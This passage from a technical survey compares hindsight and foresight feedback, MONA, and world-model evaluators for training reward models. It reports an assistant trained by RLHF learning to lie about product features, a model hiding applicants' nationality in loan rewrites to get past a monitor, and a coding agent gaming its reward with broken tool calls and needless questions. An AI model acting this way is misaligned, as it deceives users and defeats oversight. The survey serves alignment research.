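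REFORM addresses misleading features, especially superficial ones. Each new answer takes its label from the original data, so the method adds no facts about the world and keeps any wrong value judgments in those labels. No person checked the new labels in these experiments, although Pathmanathan and Huang say developers could add a round of human ratings. They don't claim the method finds every failure.

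### GIFT

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) leaves the reward model as it is and changes its input. Suppose a robot has learned from demonstrations to put a paintbrush into a backpack, and is now given modelling clay and a toothbrush. Software that compares names or pictures might match the toothbrush to the paintbrush. GIFT first has a language model compare the demonstrations with other movements and describe the person's intent, such as "pack art supplies". The language model then matches each new object to one from training that plays the same role, or marks it as irrelevant. The old reward function scores the clay as if it were a paintbrush.

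Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 objects. They measured how often the reward picked the movement a person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by about 20% on the two harder tasks and 7% on the two easier ones. The competing methods included the same language model without the inferred intent, so the intent accounts for at least part of the gain.

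The paper also gives an upper limit on the error that matching can introduce. If K is the similarity between a new state and its match, on a scale from 0 to 1, the total error is at most the sum of L × (1 − K) over all steps, where L is the maximum rate at which the reward can change as similarity falls. In the tested version, K is always 0 or 1, and accepted matches have K = 1, so their limit is zero. This limit is reassuring only if the objects the language model treats as equivalent deserve the same reward.

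GIFT targets misleading features, such as an object's look or name. The language model's general knowledge can also fill in some missing facts, such as that people use clay in art, but errors in that knowledge can cause bad matches. A wrong valuation in the original reward carries over to every new object. Amin and colleagues add that the inferred intent can be too broad or too narrow, and that the system doesn't yet abstain when its uncertainty is high.

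### Supplying missing facts

Correcting false facts requires a source of information outside the reward model. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward the model being trained for passing the check, a method Lambert describes as the newest kind of post-training. For other answers, a judge can look up facts. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a system in which a language model identifies the kind of answer it is judging, then uses web search to check factual claims or runs code to check programming and mathematics.

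A reward model that can search for facts needs a way to detect when a search is necessary. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested methods that trigger a search when a language model seems unsure. Across five models, these methods caught outdated facts at close to the rate of searching at random. A model can be as confident about a fact that has since changed as about one that is still true. A detector built specifically for outdated facts caught far more. The experiments used question-answering models, but a reward model built from one could easily inherit the problem.

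A search can also return an outdated document. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) measures how often a language model that answers correctly from memory switches to a wrong answer after reading an old document. It also compares how often the model repeats a document's answer before and after newer information replaces it. If those rates were 90% and 70%, the 20-point difference would mean that the model paid little attention to the date. A judge like that, given an old paper with the 1% harm rate, could recommend treatment A even if it had known the correct figure beforehand.

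## Asking raters to judge outcomes instead of forecasting them

A search can find published facts, but not what will happen to the next patient who follows a chatbot's advice. A rater who scores the advice immediately has to predict the consequences, and so gives *foresight feedback*. With *hindsight feedback*, the rater sees real or simulated consequences before scoring the advice.

Foresight feedback is a problem in training because the rater's forecast depends partly on what the chatbot says. Suppose raters know nothing about treatment A except what they read. If the chatbot truthfully says that A cures 70% of patients and severely harms 3%, they score the recommendation at 0.40. If it says that A harms nobody, they score it at 0.70, which is higher than the 0.50 they would give an honest recommendation of B, the better treatment. Training on these scores teaches the chatbot to recommend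 A and call it harmless. In this form of deceptive inflation, the chatbot raises its score by giving raters a false belief they didn't have before.

Now suppose the raters wait and score what happened to the patients. A averages 0.40 whatever the chatbot claimed about it, and B averages 0.50, so the chatbot no longer gets a higher score by making the false claim.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

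*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a training method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. (This is a different group from the Liang and colleagues who tested robot evaluators.) The paper defines value in two ways, both starting when a conversation with the AI ends. Let s be the state of the world at that moment, including facts the person doesn't know, and let z be the person's state of mind. EU(s, z) is the person's expected total discounted reward if the world is in state s and they act on z.

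foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

expected hindsight value = Σ P(s | w) × EU(s, z)

Both sums run over the possible states. The first weights them by b, the person's own belief after the conversation, and the second by P, the probabilities from the AI's world model, which are based on separate information w. The person's state of mind appears in both formulas because it determines what they do next, but only the foresight value also uses it to determine what they expect to result.

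Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Buying a television is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving without buying is worth 0. The assistant falsely says that one model has 8K, which leaves the shopper 95% sure that it does.

| What the assistant says | What the shopper does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This one has 8K" | Buys it | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90 | −1 |
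| "None of them has 8K" | Leaves | 0 | 0 |

The hindsight figures assume that the world model knows the television's real resolution.

### How the method works

The simplest way to give raters hindsight is to delay their feedback until people have felt the consequences, an option whose benefits a 2024 workshop abstract of *RLHS* analyses in theory. But waiting is slow, and it exposes real people to bad advice. RLHS therefore simulates the consequences:

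1. The assistant answers a customer's questions about three products.
2. A simulated customer decides which one to buy, or buys nothing.
3. A world model generates the outcome, such as whether the product has the feature the customer needs.
4. A rater compares the service of two shops, with both conversations and both outcomes in view, and picks the better one.
5. Training adjusts the assistant to make the preferred kind of service more likely, either through a reward model and PPO or directly through direct preference optimization (DPO).

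In the experiments, the language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, the world model and the rater. The comparison method, ordinary RLHF, was the same except that it skipped step 3, so the rater judged the conversation and the decision without seeing an outcome.

Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on the error from showing raters only the first N steps of the consequences. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference in value between two runs can be off by at most γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the limit is 99 if the rater sees nothing beyond the present step, 36 after 100 steps and 0.65 after 500. A drug that causes harm after a year can still look safe to a rater who sees only the first month. The limit doesn't cover errors the simulator makes in the steps the rater does see.

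### Shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues trained two small assistants, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons each and tested them on 1,200 shopping scenarios. The assistant usually knew eight features of each product, while the customer could see at most the price. When price mattered, the score for a suitable purchase was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price the customer paid. In most tests the rater had *partial hindsight*, meaning the rater saw the outcome only for the product the customer bought.

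The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B. The rating is the simulated customer's satisfaction, and both measures run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Feedback | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. They would have done better to buy nothing, which scores 0. Hindsight training raised the average to 0.18, which is only modestly better than buying nothing. It also lowered satisfaction from the equivalent of 4.9 out of 5 to 3.8 with PPO, so a company that tracked only satisfaction would have kept the more harmful assistant.

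A later paper by the same group, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined what RLHF had done to these assistants. It varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product and counted how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature the customer wanted. These are the figures for Llama-3-8B:

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature, before RLHF | Claimed the feature, after RLHF |
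|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To find out what the assistant "believed", Liang and colleagues asked it the same question in multiple-choice form and measured the probability it gave each answer. They concluded that the assistant's claims no longer reliably matched its beliefs, though it hadn't become much more confused about the products. So its world model was mostly intact. The customer was the one who held the false forecast, and training had rewarded the assistant for causing it.

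In the ACL version of the RLHS paper, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) add tests on restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, and report that hindsight substantially improved alignment there too. Each restaurant or course has eight attributes, such as the freshness of the fish or the instructor's background, and each attribute is good, bad or unspecified. The task is still to report hidden attributes honestly, so these tests provide little evidence about advice whose results are hard to predict.

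Training also had small effects on other tasks. On a yes-or-no test of spotting false answers, Llama-3-8B scored 57% before training, 50% after RLHF and 58% after hindsight training.

### The human study

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with a Llama-3-8B assistant trained by DPO. In each of ten scenarios, ten people used the RLHF version and ten used the RLHS version. Each participant received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

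| Measure | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People couldn't tell the two assistants apart until they saw the outcome. Liang and colleagues found that immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the RLHS assistant, but found no significant correlation for the RLHF one. A developer who collected only immediate ratings of the RLHF assistant would have learned little about whether it helped.

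The study is good evidence that the damage found in simulation also happens to people. It is weaker evidence of how large the damage is, because participants didn't spend their own money and the assistants' answers were written in advance. The 100 people per version reacted to the same ten sets of answers, so the very small p-values (4 × 10⁻⁸ for true utility) reflect differences between people far more than the range of things an assistant might say.

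The raters used in training were language models, so a separate study checked whether their choices matched people's. In ten scenarios with 30 participants each, the model always preferred the same shop as the human majority. But ten scenarios is a small sample. If the true rate of agreement were only 74%, the model would still match the majority in all ten about 5% of the time.

### When the simulator is wrong

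RLHS's central claim is that simulated outcomes help even if they come from the AI's own imperfect world model. To test this, Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model. With PPO, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 for RLHF. The method kept most of its benefit even though the small model predicted outcomes less accurately.

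This method works only if the simulation of the facts does not depend on the answer the rater is judging. If the simulator is a language model, the developer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. If the prompt includes the assistant's false claim that a television has 8K, the simulator may predict that the customer unpacks an 8K television, and the rater would then reward the lie again.

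The condition removes the reward for distorting a forecast, but the forecast can still be wrong. Suppose the television really has 4K, but the simulator gives a probability p that it has 8K. A purchase then scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, whatever the assistant said to bring it about.

| Simulator's p | Score for a purchase | Score for leaving | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | The honest answer |
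| 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 | The honest answer |
| 0.7 | +0.4 | 0 | Any answer that gets the customer to buy |

At 0.2 the simulator is wrong, but the training is still sound. At 0.7 the assistant has a strong incentive to influence the customer, and telling the customer that the television has 8K would work. This is model exploitation again, with the customer's decision in place of the agent's own action. Liang and colleagues are right that the assistant has no incentive to manipulate the simulator's errors, but it can still benefit from the errors that are already there.

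The ablation with the small simulator is a limited test of this, because predicting whether a product has a listed feature is about as easy as forecasting gets. The errors that matter are systematic, such as always putting treatment A's harm rate at 1%. If a simulator made that error, raters would see an average outcome of 0.60 for A and keep preferring it to B.

### What a single outcome hides

Even with a perfect simulator, partial hindsight can fail to show the rater that a better option existed. In a failure case that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two machines had them, one at $770 and one at $950. The assistant trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 machine and said it was the only one that qualified. The customer bought it and found that the racks adjusted, but didn't learn about the cheaper machine. By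 the study's measure, the purchase was worth 770/950 = 0.81, not 1. Showing the rater full information about every product, which Liang and colleagues call *oracle hindsight*, would expose the omission, but in real life people usually have only partial hindsight.

Chance can also mislead raters when outcomes vary. Suppose a rater sees what happened to one patient who took treatment A and one who took treatment B. A's patient does better 35% of the time, for instance by recovering when B's patient doesn't. B's patient does better 16.5% of the time, and the rest are ties. The rater will prefer A about twice as often as B, even though A's rare disasters make B better on average, because each comparison records only which patient did better and not by how much. This happens even though the rater has good values and correct facts. A rater who saw the results of a thousand patients on each treatment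 would be much less likely to make this mistake.

### MONA and deliberate foresight

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) argues for deliberately using foresight feedback, because judging an agent that takes many steps by its outcomes can reward a strategy that nobody would have approved. The paper calls this *multi-step reward hacking* when at least two steps of an undesired strategy were needed together to earn a high total reward. In *single-step reward hacking*, one bad action scores well by itself.

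MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, training makes the agent choose the action with the highest

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's forecast of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards never flow back to earlier actions, as if the discount were 0. An agent trained this way gains nothing by preparing a trick that will pay off later, unless the overseer already thinks that the preparation looks useful.

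One experiment used invented loan applications. A language model rewrote each application without stating the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewrite. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the data, the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time, while nationality always did. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning avoided the penalty but still used nationality, by describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality changed its decisions. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

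Farquhar and colleagues then based the approval on outcomes. A frozen model read the rewrite and made the decision, and the score of that decision was the approval. The hidden signal came back, and they cite this result against RLHS as a concrete case of hindsight feedback going wrong.

The independence condition would not have prevented it. That condition keeps the AI's output out of the simulator's beliefs about the world, but the output must still reach the decision-maker, or it would have no consequences to judge. The nationality signal reached the decision-maker this way. The decision was also "correct" when judged against the data, so a rater looking only at the outcome would have had no reason to object.

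MONA has the opposite weakness. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it does have an incentive to control the approval itself, for example by persuading a human overseer that an action will turn out well. When a conversation consists of a single answer, MONA works much like ordinary RLHF, and it would do nothing about the assistant that lies about televisions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and would leave such cases to *scalable oversight*, a family of methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided.

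MONA can also reduce performance. In its match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move that top players first thought was a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have trained the program not to play it. Better forecasters would help, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest using prediction markets or whole research teams. But traders might notice the hidden nationality signal, correctly predict a high score and bid up the approval without anyone telling the overseer why.

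Whether to use hindsight or foresight depends on where deception is likely to happen. Hindsight suits advice that someone acts on once and whose result is easy to recognise, while foresight is better for long tasks in which people can follow each step but a good final result could hide how the agent got it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and advised trying better monitoring first.

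### Training on real outcomes

Two methods learn from the real consequences that arrive soonest, so they need no simulator. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) treats the user's next message as evidence about the previous answer. The model recalculates the probability of each word in its answer after reading that message. If a word's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.1 once the model has read a complaint, training makes the word less likely. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) does something similar for agents. A "hindsight teacher" reads the task, the agent's action and the action's actual result, and the agent learns to match the teacher's probabilities without seeing that result.

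Both methods still depend on a model to interpret what happened, and the first consequence isn't always the important one. For example, a customer who has just heard that a television has 8K will probably say thank you.

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, waits longer. In March 2026 it described retraining its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. In a test against the previous version, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor says the signal is noisy and retraining requires large batches of data. The hospital would have the same problem, since at treatment A's true harm rate it would need about 1,500 patients on each treatment before B's lead of 0.10 reached twice its standard error.

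The agent still gamed its reward when trained on real outcomes, a problem Cursor calls "especially acute" in this kind of training. The programming news site daily.dev, summarizing the post, reports that the model learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing broken tool calls, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Putting off edits helped it avoid rejection, because an edit can't be rejected until it is made.

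## Separating the world model from the outcome scorer

RLHS uses its simulator only during training, so afterwards the simulator's forecasts remain only in the assistant's weights, mixed with the raters' preferences. If a new trial shows that treatment A harms three times as many patients as the simulator predicted, the developer has to rerun the simulation and retrain the assistant. A *two-part evaluator* avoids this by keeping forecasts and judgments in separate components.

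The first component is a world model, which lists the possible outcomes of an action and gives each one a probability. The second is an *outcome scorer*, which rates each outcome from a description, without knowing which action led to it. The system then multiplies each rating by the outcome's probability and adds the results. This is the hospital program's formula, except that P now comes from the world model and U from the scorer. Correcting treatment A's harm rate therefore changes the world model but not the scorer.

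### What survives when the world changes

The main argument for separating the world model from the outcome scorer is that when the environment's transitions change, a correct reward function stays correct, but a learned value function becomes wrong wherever it relied on the old transitions.

Suppose a robot carries medicine from a hospital pharmacy to a ward. Each step subtracts 1 from its score, and reaching the ward adds 10. The lift route takes two steps, from the pharmacy to the lift and from the lift to the ward. The ramp route takes five, because it passes four landings. The lift breaks after the robot has learned the value of every location.

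| Location | Learned value | Correct value after the lift breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 9 | 4 |
| Pharmacy | 8 | 5 |
| First landing | 7 | 6 |
| Second landing | 7 | 7 |
| Third landing | 8 | 8 |
| Fourth landing | 9 | 9 |

The learned values are wrong at the three locations where the best route used the lift. A robot that relies on them goes to the lift and stays there. Even if it notices that the lift no longer moves, it calculates that waiting one more step is worth −1 + 9 = 8 and going back to the pharmacy is worth −1 + 8 = 7. The reward rule is still right, so a robot that keeps the rule, updates its transition function and recalculates the values will take the ramp.

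This separation works only if the reward contains no forecasts. If a rater had given the lift a bonus because it leads to the ward, the bonus would remain after the lift broke.

### Checking the two parts

Separation also makes errors easier to find, because we can check forecasts against events and scores against people's judgments. If the model forecasts that treatment A will severely harm 1% of patients but the true rate is 3%, a hospital treating 300 patients would see about 9 cases instead of the predicted 3. A count that high would occur less than 1% of the time if the forecast were right, so the hospital could reject the forecast. Showing that A is worse than B would take far more patients.

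The hospital can test the score by asking people whether they would rather stay as they are or take a treatment that cures everyone it doesn't severely harm. Answering requires no medical knowledge. If severe harm scores −10, they should refuse once the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. If they would accept up to a 20% chance, −4 describes their values better.

It is less obvious how to test forecasts written as text. Developers usually check whether a predicted state matches the real one word for word. In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues argue that this reveals too little about how an agent will behave. They take an action from a recorded run and compare how likely a fixed reference agent is to choose it after seeing the real state and after seeing the predicted one. Training world models to keep those probabilities close helped most in a simulated web shop.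 Developers could test a two-part evaluator similarly, by comparing its scorer's ratings of the real and predicted outcomes. But this check would miss errors in predicting any kind of harm that the scorer ignores.

Good forecasts also don't help an agent that uses them badly. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine vision-language models a simulator that copied the real environment exactly. On average across four kinds of task, six models did worse with the simulator, two did slightly better and one did the same. Llama-4-Maverick used it in over 99% of tasks, yet its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A two-part evaluator leaves less room for this failure because a fixed formula combines the forecasts with the scores.

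### ReQueST: labelling imagined behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, an early system of this kind, for agents that don't know their environment's dynamics or the user's reward. ReQueST learns a reward instead of a value function or a policy because a reward can transfer to environments with different dynamics or starting states.

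ReQueST first trains a world model on random behaviour. It then uses the model to invent runs for the user to label, and it looks for four kinds:

- runs on which several copies of the reward model disagree
- runs with a high predicted reward, which may reveal reward hacking
- runs with a low predicted reward, which supply examples of danger
- runs unlike any that the user has already labelled

The user marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward model learns from these labels. Finally, the agent plans with the learned reward and the world model.

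In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. During training it started near the goal, so it almost never encountered the trap, but during testing it started near the trap. ReQueST could get feedback about the trap without sending the agent there. It learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. Methods that used feedback only on the agent's real behaviour learned to recognise none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

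The labels in this task depended only on where a step ended, so they needed no forecast. But a program that knew the true reward supplied them, and people might find some invented runs hard to interpret. The test also changed only the starting position, not the dynamics, so it doesn't show that the learned reward would still work if, say, a lift broke.

### Scoring a described state

*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces StateFactory, a newer approach that needs no training on rewards. StateFactory uses a language model to turn a text observation into a list of objects with attributes. It describes the goal in the same form and scores the state by its similarity to the goal.

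For each object in the goal, StateFactory finds the best match in the current state. It multiplies the similarity of the two objects' identities by the average similarity of their attributes, then averages the results over the goal's objects. Suppose the goal is a hot mug in a cabinet, and the mug is hot but still on the table. If "on the table" and "in the cabinet" have a similarity of 0.2, the state scores 1 × (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6.

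Shen and colleagues also built a benchmark of 2,454 recorded runs in five text environments, including AlfWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments). The true reward rises in equal steps from 0 to 1 in an expert's run and stays at 0 in a failed run. They measure error with the EPIC distance, which is 0 if predicted and true rewards are perfectly correlated, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exactly opposed.

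| Evaluator | AlfWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | BlocksWorld | TextWorld | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on AlfWorld | 0.212 | 0.542 | 0.618 | 0.596 | 0.414 | 0.476 |
| Reward model trained on all five | 0.178 | 0.283 | 0.285 | 0.489 | 0.177 | 0.282 |
| Language-model judge | 0.366 | 0.391 | 0.374 | 0.363 | 0.115 | 0.322 |
| StateFactory | 0.285 | 0.288 | 0.286 | 0.427 | 0.201 | 0.297 |

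The reward model trained only on AlfWorld did well there and badly elsewhere, as expected from the transfer argument. StateFactory came close to the model trained on all five environments. But the judge beat StateFactory on BlocksWorld and TextWorld using the same language model, so an explicit list of objects isn't always an advantage.

The scores also helped a language-model agent choose actions. When it used them to rank its options, the share of tasks it completed rose from 34% to 56% in AlfWorld and from 23% to 35% in ScienceWorld. Shen and colleagues combined StateFactory with a learned world model only in a preliminary case study, so these results are mainly evidence about the scorer.

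The benchmark's "true reward" also depends on forecasts. It gives credit for progress, and a state counts as progress because of what it makes possible. An agent that received this score at every step could collect more reward by waiting near the goal, like the Atari agent on its ladder.

### Where the forecast stops

A world model can't simulate a patient's whole life, so its forecast has to stop somewhere. If later events matter, the evaluator needs a value estimate for the last predicted state. That estimate is itself a forecast, so the scorer still involves prediction.

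The training method WM-PPO deals with this problem at every step. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*. (They are not the group that measured overoptimisation.) The agent gets a reward of 1 if it completes a task within 40 steps and 0 otherwise.

1. The agent proposes four actions and carries out the first.
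2. For each different action, a world model predicts the next message from the environment.
3. If the message reports success or failure, the action scores 1 or 0. Otherwise, a value function estimates the chance of success from the predicted state.
4. Training makes the highest-scoring action more likely, which is the *policy channel*. It also moves the value of the current state towards the average of the four scores, which is the *value channel*.

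The agent also returns to some earlier states, tries a different action and plays on to the end. The method uses these real results to set how much weight its scores get. If higher-scoring actions haven't led to better results in recent comparisons with a similar score gap, new comparisons of that kind get no weight.

With a similar number of real steps, WM-PPO had a higher success rate than ordinary PPO in both ALFWorld (87.5% vs. 63.5%) and ScienceWorld (52.9% vs. 39.3%). To find out where WM-PPO's scores were reliable, Gao and colleagues looked at pairs of actions that had led to different real results late in ScienceWorld training. The table shows how often the better action had the higher score, where guessing would give 50%.

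| What the world model predicted | Without the value channel | With the value channel |
|---|---|---|
| One of the actions ends the task | 95% | 95% |
| Both actions let the task continue | 55% | 62% |

The scores were nearly always right when the forecast reached the end of the task. When it stopped earlier, they depended entirely on the value function, which was only a little better than guessing. The value channel helped, but scores from these shorter forecasts were still less accurate.

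Another version of the method scored actions directly, without predicting their consequences. It was compared with a version that predicted consequences first, and neither used the value channel. For the pairs with the largest gaps between scores, direct scoring favoured the better action 76% of the time, and predicting first did so 85% of the time. The advantage came mainly from commands that commit the agent to an answer, since the next message often reveals their effect. Final success rates in ScienceWorld were nearly the same, at 46.1% for direct scoring and 47.2% for predicting first.

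The world model also needed regular updates. In a single run with a frozen world model, the share of messages it predicted exactly fell from 81% to 68% as the agent reached new situations, and the final success rate was only 38.7%.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses a method called MCVL to decide which experiences an agent should learn from. When an observed reward differs from the reward model's prediction, MCVL trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it. It simulates both, adds up the predicted rewards for n steps, and estimates the remaining reward with a value function. The agent keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as high as the other. MCVL also includes a formula for how much is lost by stopping the simulation early.

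If the evaluator's score for a policy is never wrong by more than ε, accepting an experience can't make the resulting policy worse by more than 2ε. MCVL also never rejects an experience that would improve the policy by more than 2ε. The evaluator's error has a limit of its own:

ε ≤ ε_R × (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ) + γⁿ × ε_Q

ε_R is the largest error in the reward model and ε_Q the largest error in the value function. The table uses a discount of 0.99, reward errors of up to 0.01 and value errors of up to 5.

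| Steps simulated | Limit from the reward model | Limit from the value function | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 1.20 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 1.03 |

Longer simulations make the value function matter less, but the formula assumes a perfect world model. If the model misplaces one percentage point of probability at each step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then by Lobel and Parr's reasoning, the error in the rewards from the first 100 steps alone could grow by up to about 20. A developer therefore has to choose between relying on the value function early and relying on the world model for longer.

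MCVL did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks. In one grid world, a button gave a false reward of 5 but moved a box the wrong way, and MCVL left those presses out of its training. Nearly all these tests used the environment's real dynamics to compare the copies. A learned world model worked as well in the one simple task where Opryshko and colleagues tried it. MCVL also needs initial data without reward hacking, and it can't catch a mistake that its reward model already makes.

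### Guarantees and guardrails

Two larger proposals use this separation to decide whether an AI system is safe, rather than to score each action. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

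A verifier needs a world model to check rules about outcomes, such as "never recommend a dose that poisons the patient". Without one, it can check only rules about outputs, such as "never name a dose above 50 mg". Unlike with a reward, a system can fully satisfy a specification. It then gains nothing by searching for more extreme plans, which reduces the pressure to exploit errors in the world model.

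The proof is only as reliable as the world model. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least 0.999ⁿ after n steps. This lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps but 37% after 1,000.

Critics may object that the world is too complex for any such model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They add that if an AI can plan well enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last reply is weaker, because people might be unable to read or check the AI's accurate model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that models of human behaviour may have to be either less accurate or less clear. They suggest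 listing a range of things people might do and proving that the plan is safe for all of them.

Yoshua Bengio's group proposed the other design, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Its world model generates theories that could explain the data and weights them by how simple they are and how well they fit. A second component, the inference machine, uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. The system has no goals of its own. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability is too high.

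Averaging over theories can reveal a danger that the most likely theory misses. Suppose a drug's harm rate is 1% under one theory, which has a weight of 90%, and 21% under another, which has a weight of 10%. The average is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 21% = 3%. A guardrail with a 2% limit would block the drug, but would allow it if it used only the most likely theory. The design is just as cautious about the meaning of "harm", and blocks an action if a violation is too likely under any plausible reading of the safety rule.

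A guardrail of this kind leaves out much of what an outcome scorer provides. With a fixed limit of 2%, it would block a drug with a 3% harm rate whether the drug treated a cold or an otherwise fatal disease. The guardrail also has to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, which could be expensive.

Both designs began as research plans. ARIA, the British government research agency where Dalrymple worked, has funded research on the first through its Safeguarded AI programme. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the second. The plan for Scientist AI starts with a guardrail made by fine-tuning an existing language model. A system trained from scratch to estimate probabilities would come later, and the stronger safety claims apply only to that system. One of these claims, that the system has no freedom to choose its answers, assumes perfect training, which a real network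 can only approximate.

### What the description leaves out

An outcome scorer can score only what the description includes. StateFactory's score covers only the objects named in the goal, so it misses side effects. A robot that smashes a plate while putting the mug away gets the same score as a careful one. The filtering is deliberate, and it made the measure of progress more accurate. StateFactory's average error was 0.57 when it compared raw observations with the goal and 0.30 when it compared lists of objects and attributes.

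A description can also record how things look instead of how they are. In one of MCVL's grid worlds, an agent has to water tomatoes, but it can put a bucket over its head that makes every tomato look watered. MCVL prevented this trick only when its world model tracked the real state of the tomatoes.

Dalrymple and colleagues would require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to overestimate effects where it can't be exact. This helps with harms that the specification already mentions. People could also ask Scientist AI further questions before they score an outcome, such as whether anyone besides the patient might suffer, but someone still has to think of those questions.

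### When the concepts don't match

Even a complete description may lack the concepts people use to state their values. Doctors care whether patients recover, but a hospital's world model might predict only blood pressure, hormone levels and the date of discharge. Someone has to decide which combinations of these count as recovery.

Peter de Blanc described a version of this problem in 2011 and called it an ontological crisis. If an agent's goal refers to things in its current world model, replacing that model with a better one can leave the goal undefined. De Blanc suggested matching the states of the old model to those of the new one so that the two behave as similarly as possible, then using that match to redefine the goal in the new model.

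John Wentworth described the "pointers problem" in 2020. People value things that exist in their own picture of the world, such as a friend's happiness, and can't observe many of them directly. An AI could predict every measurement correctly without having anything in its model that corresponds to those things. Better predictions alone therefore wouldn't be enough to specify what the scorer should evaluate.

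The most practical reply is to have the world model describe outcomes in ordinary language, as Scientist AI may do. Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss specifications in which neural networks learn to connect human concepts with physical states. Both replies depend on a learned translation, and its quality can matter a lot. In StateFactory, using a weaker component to compare meanings raised the error from 0.30 to 0.45.

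Like a reward model, a learned translation can rely on a misleading feature. If the network labeled patients "recovered" whenever they went home within ten days, it would include patients the hospital had sent home to die. People can correct such a mistake by comparing the network's labels with their own, but only for the kinds of cases they check.

### When both parts make the same mistake

If a developer uses one language model for both the forecasts and the scores, its errors in the two could point in the same direction. In reality, severe harm lowers treatment A's score by 3% × 10 = 0.30.

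| Harm rate in the forecast | Score for severe harm | Effect on A's score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | −10 | −0.30 |
| 1% | −30 | −0.30 |
| 1% | −10 | −0.10 |
| 1% | −3 | −0.03 |

In the second row, two mistakes happen to cancel. A model whose training data played down drugs' side effects is more likely to produce the last row, because it would both underestimate how often harm occurs and describe it as less serious than it is.

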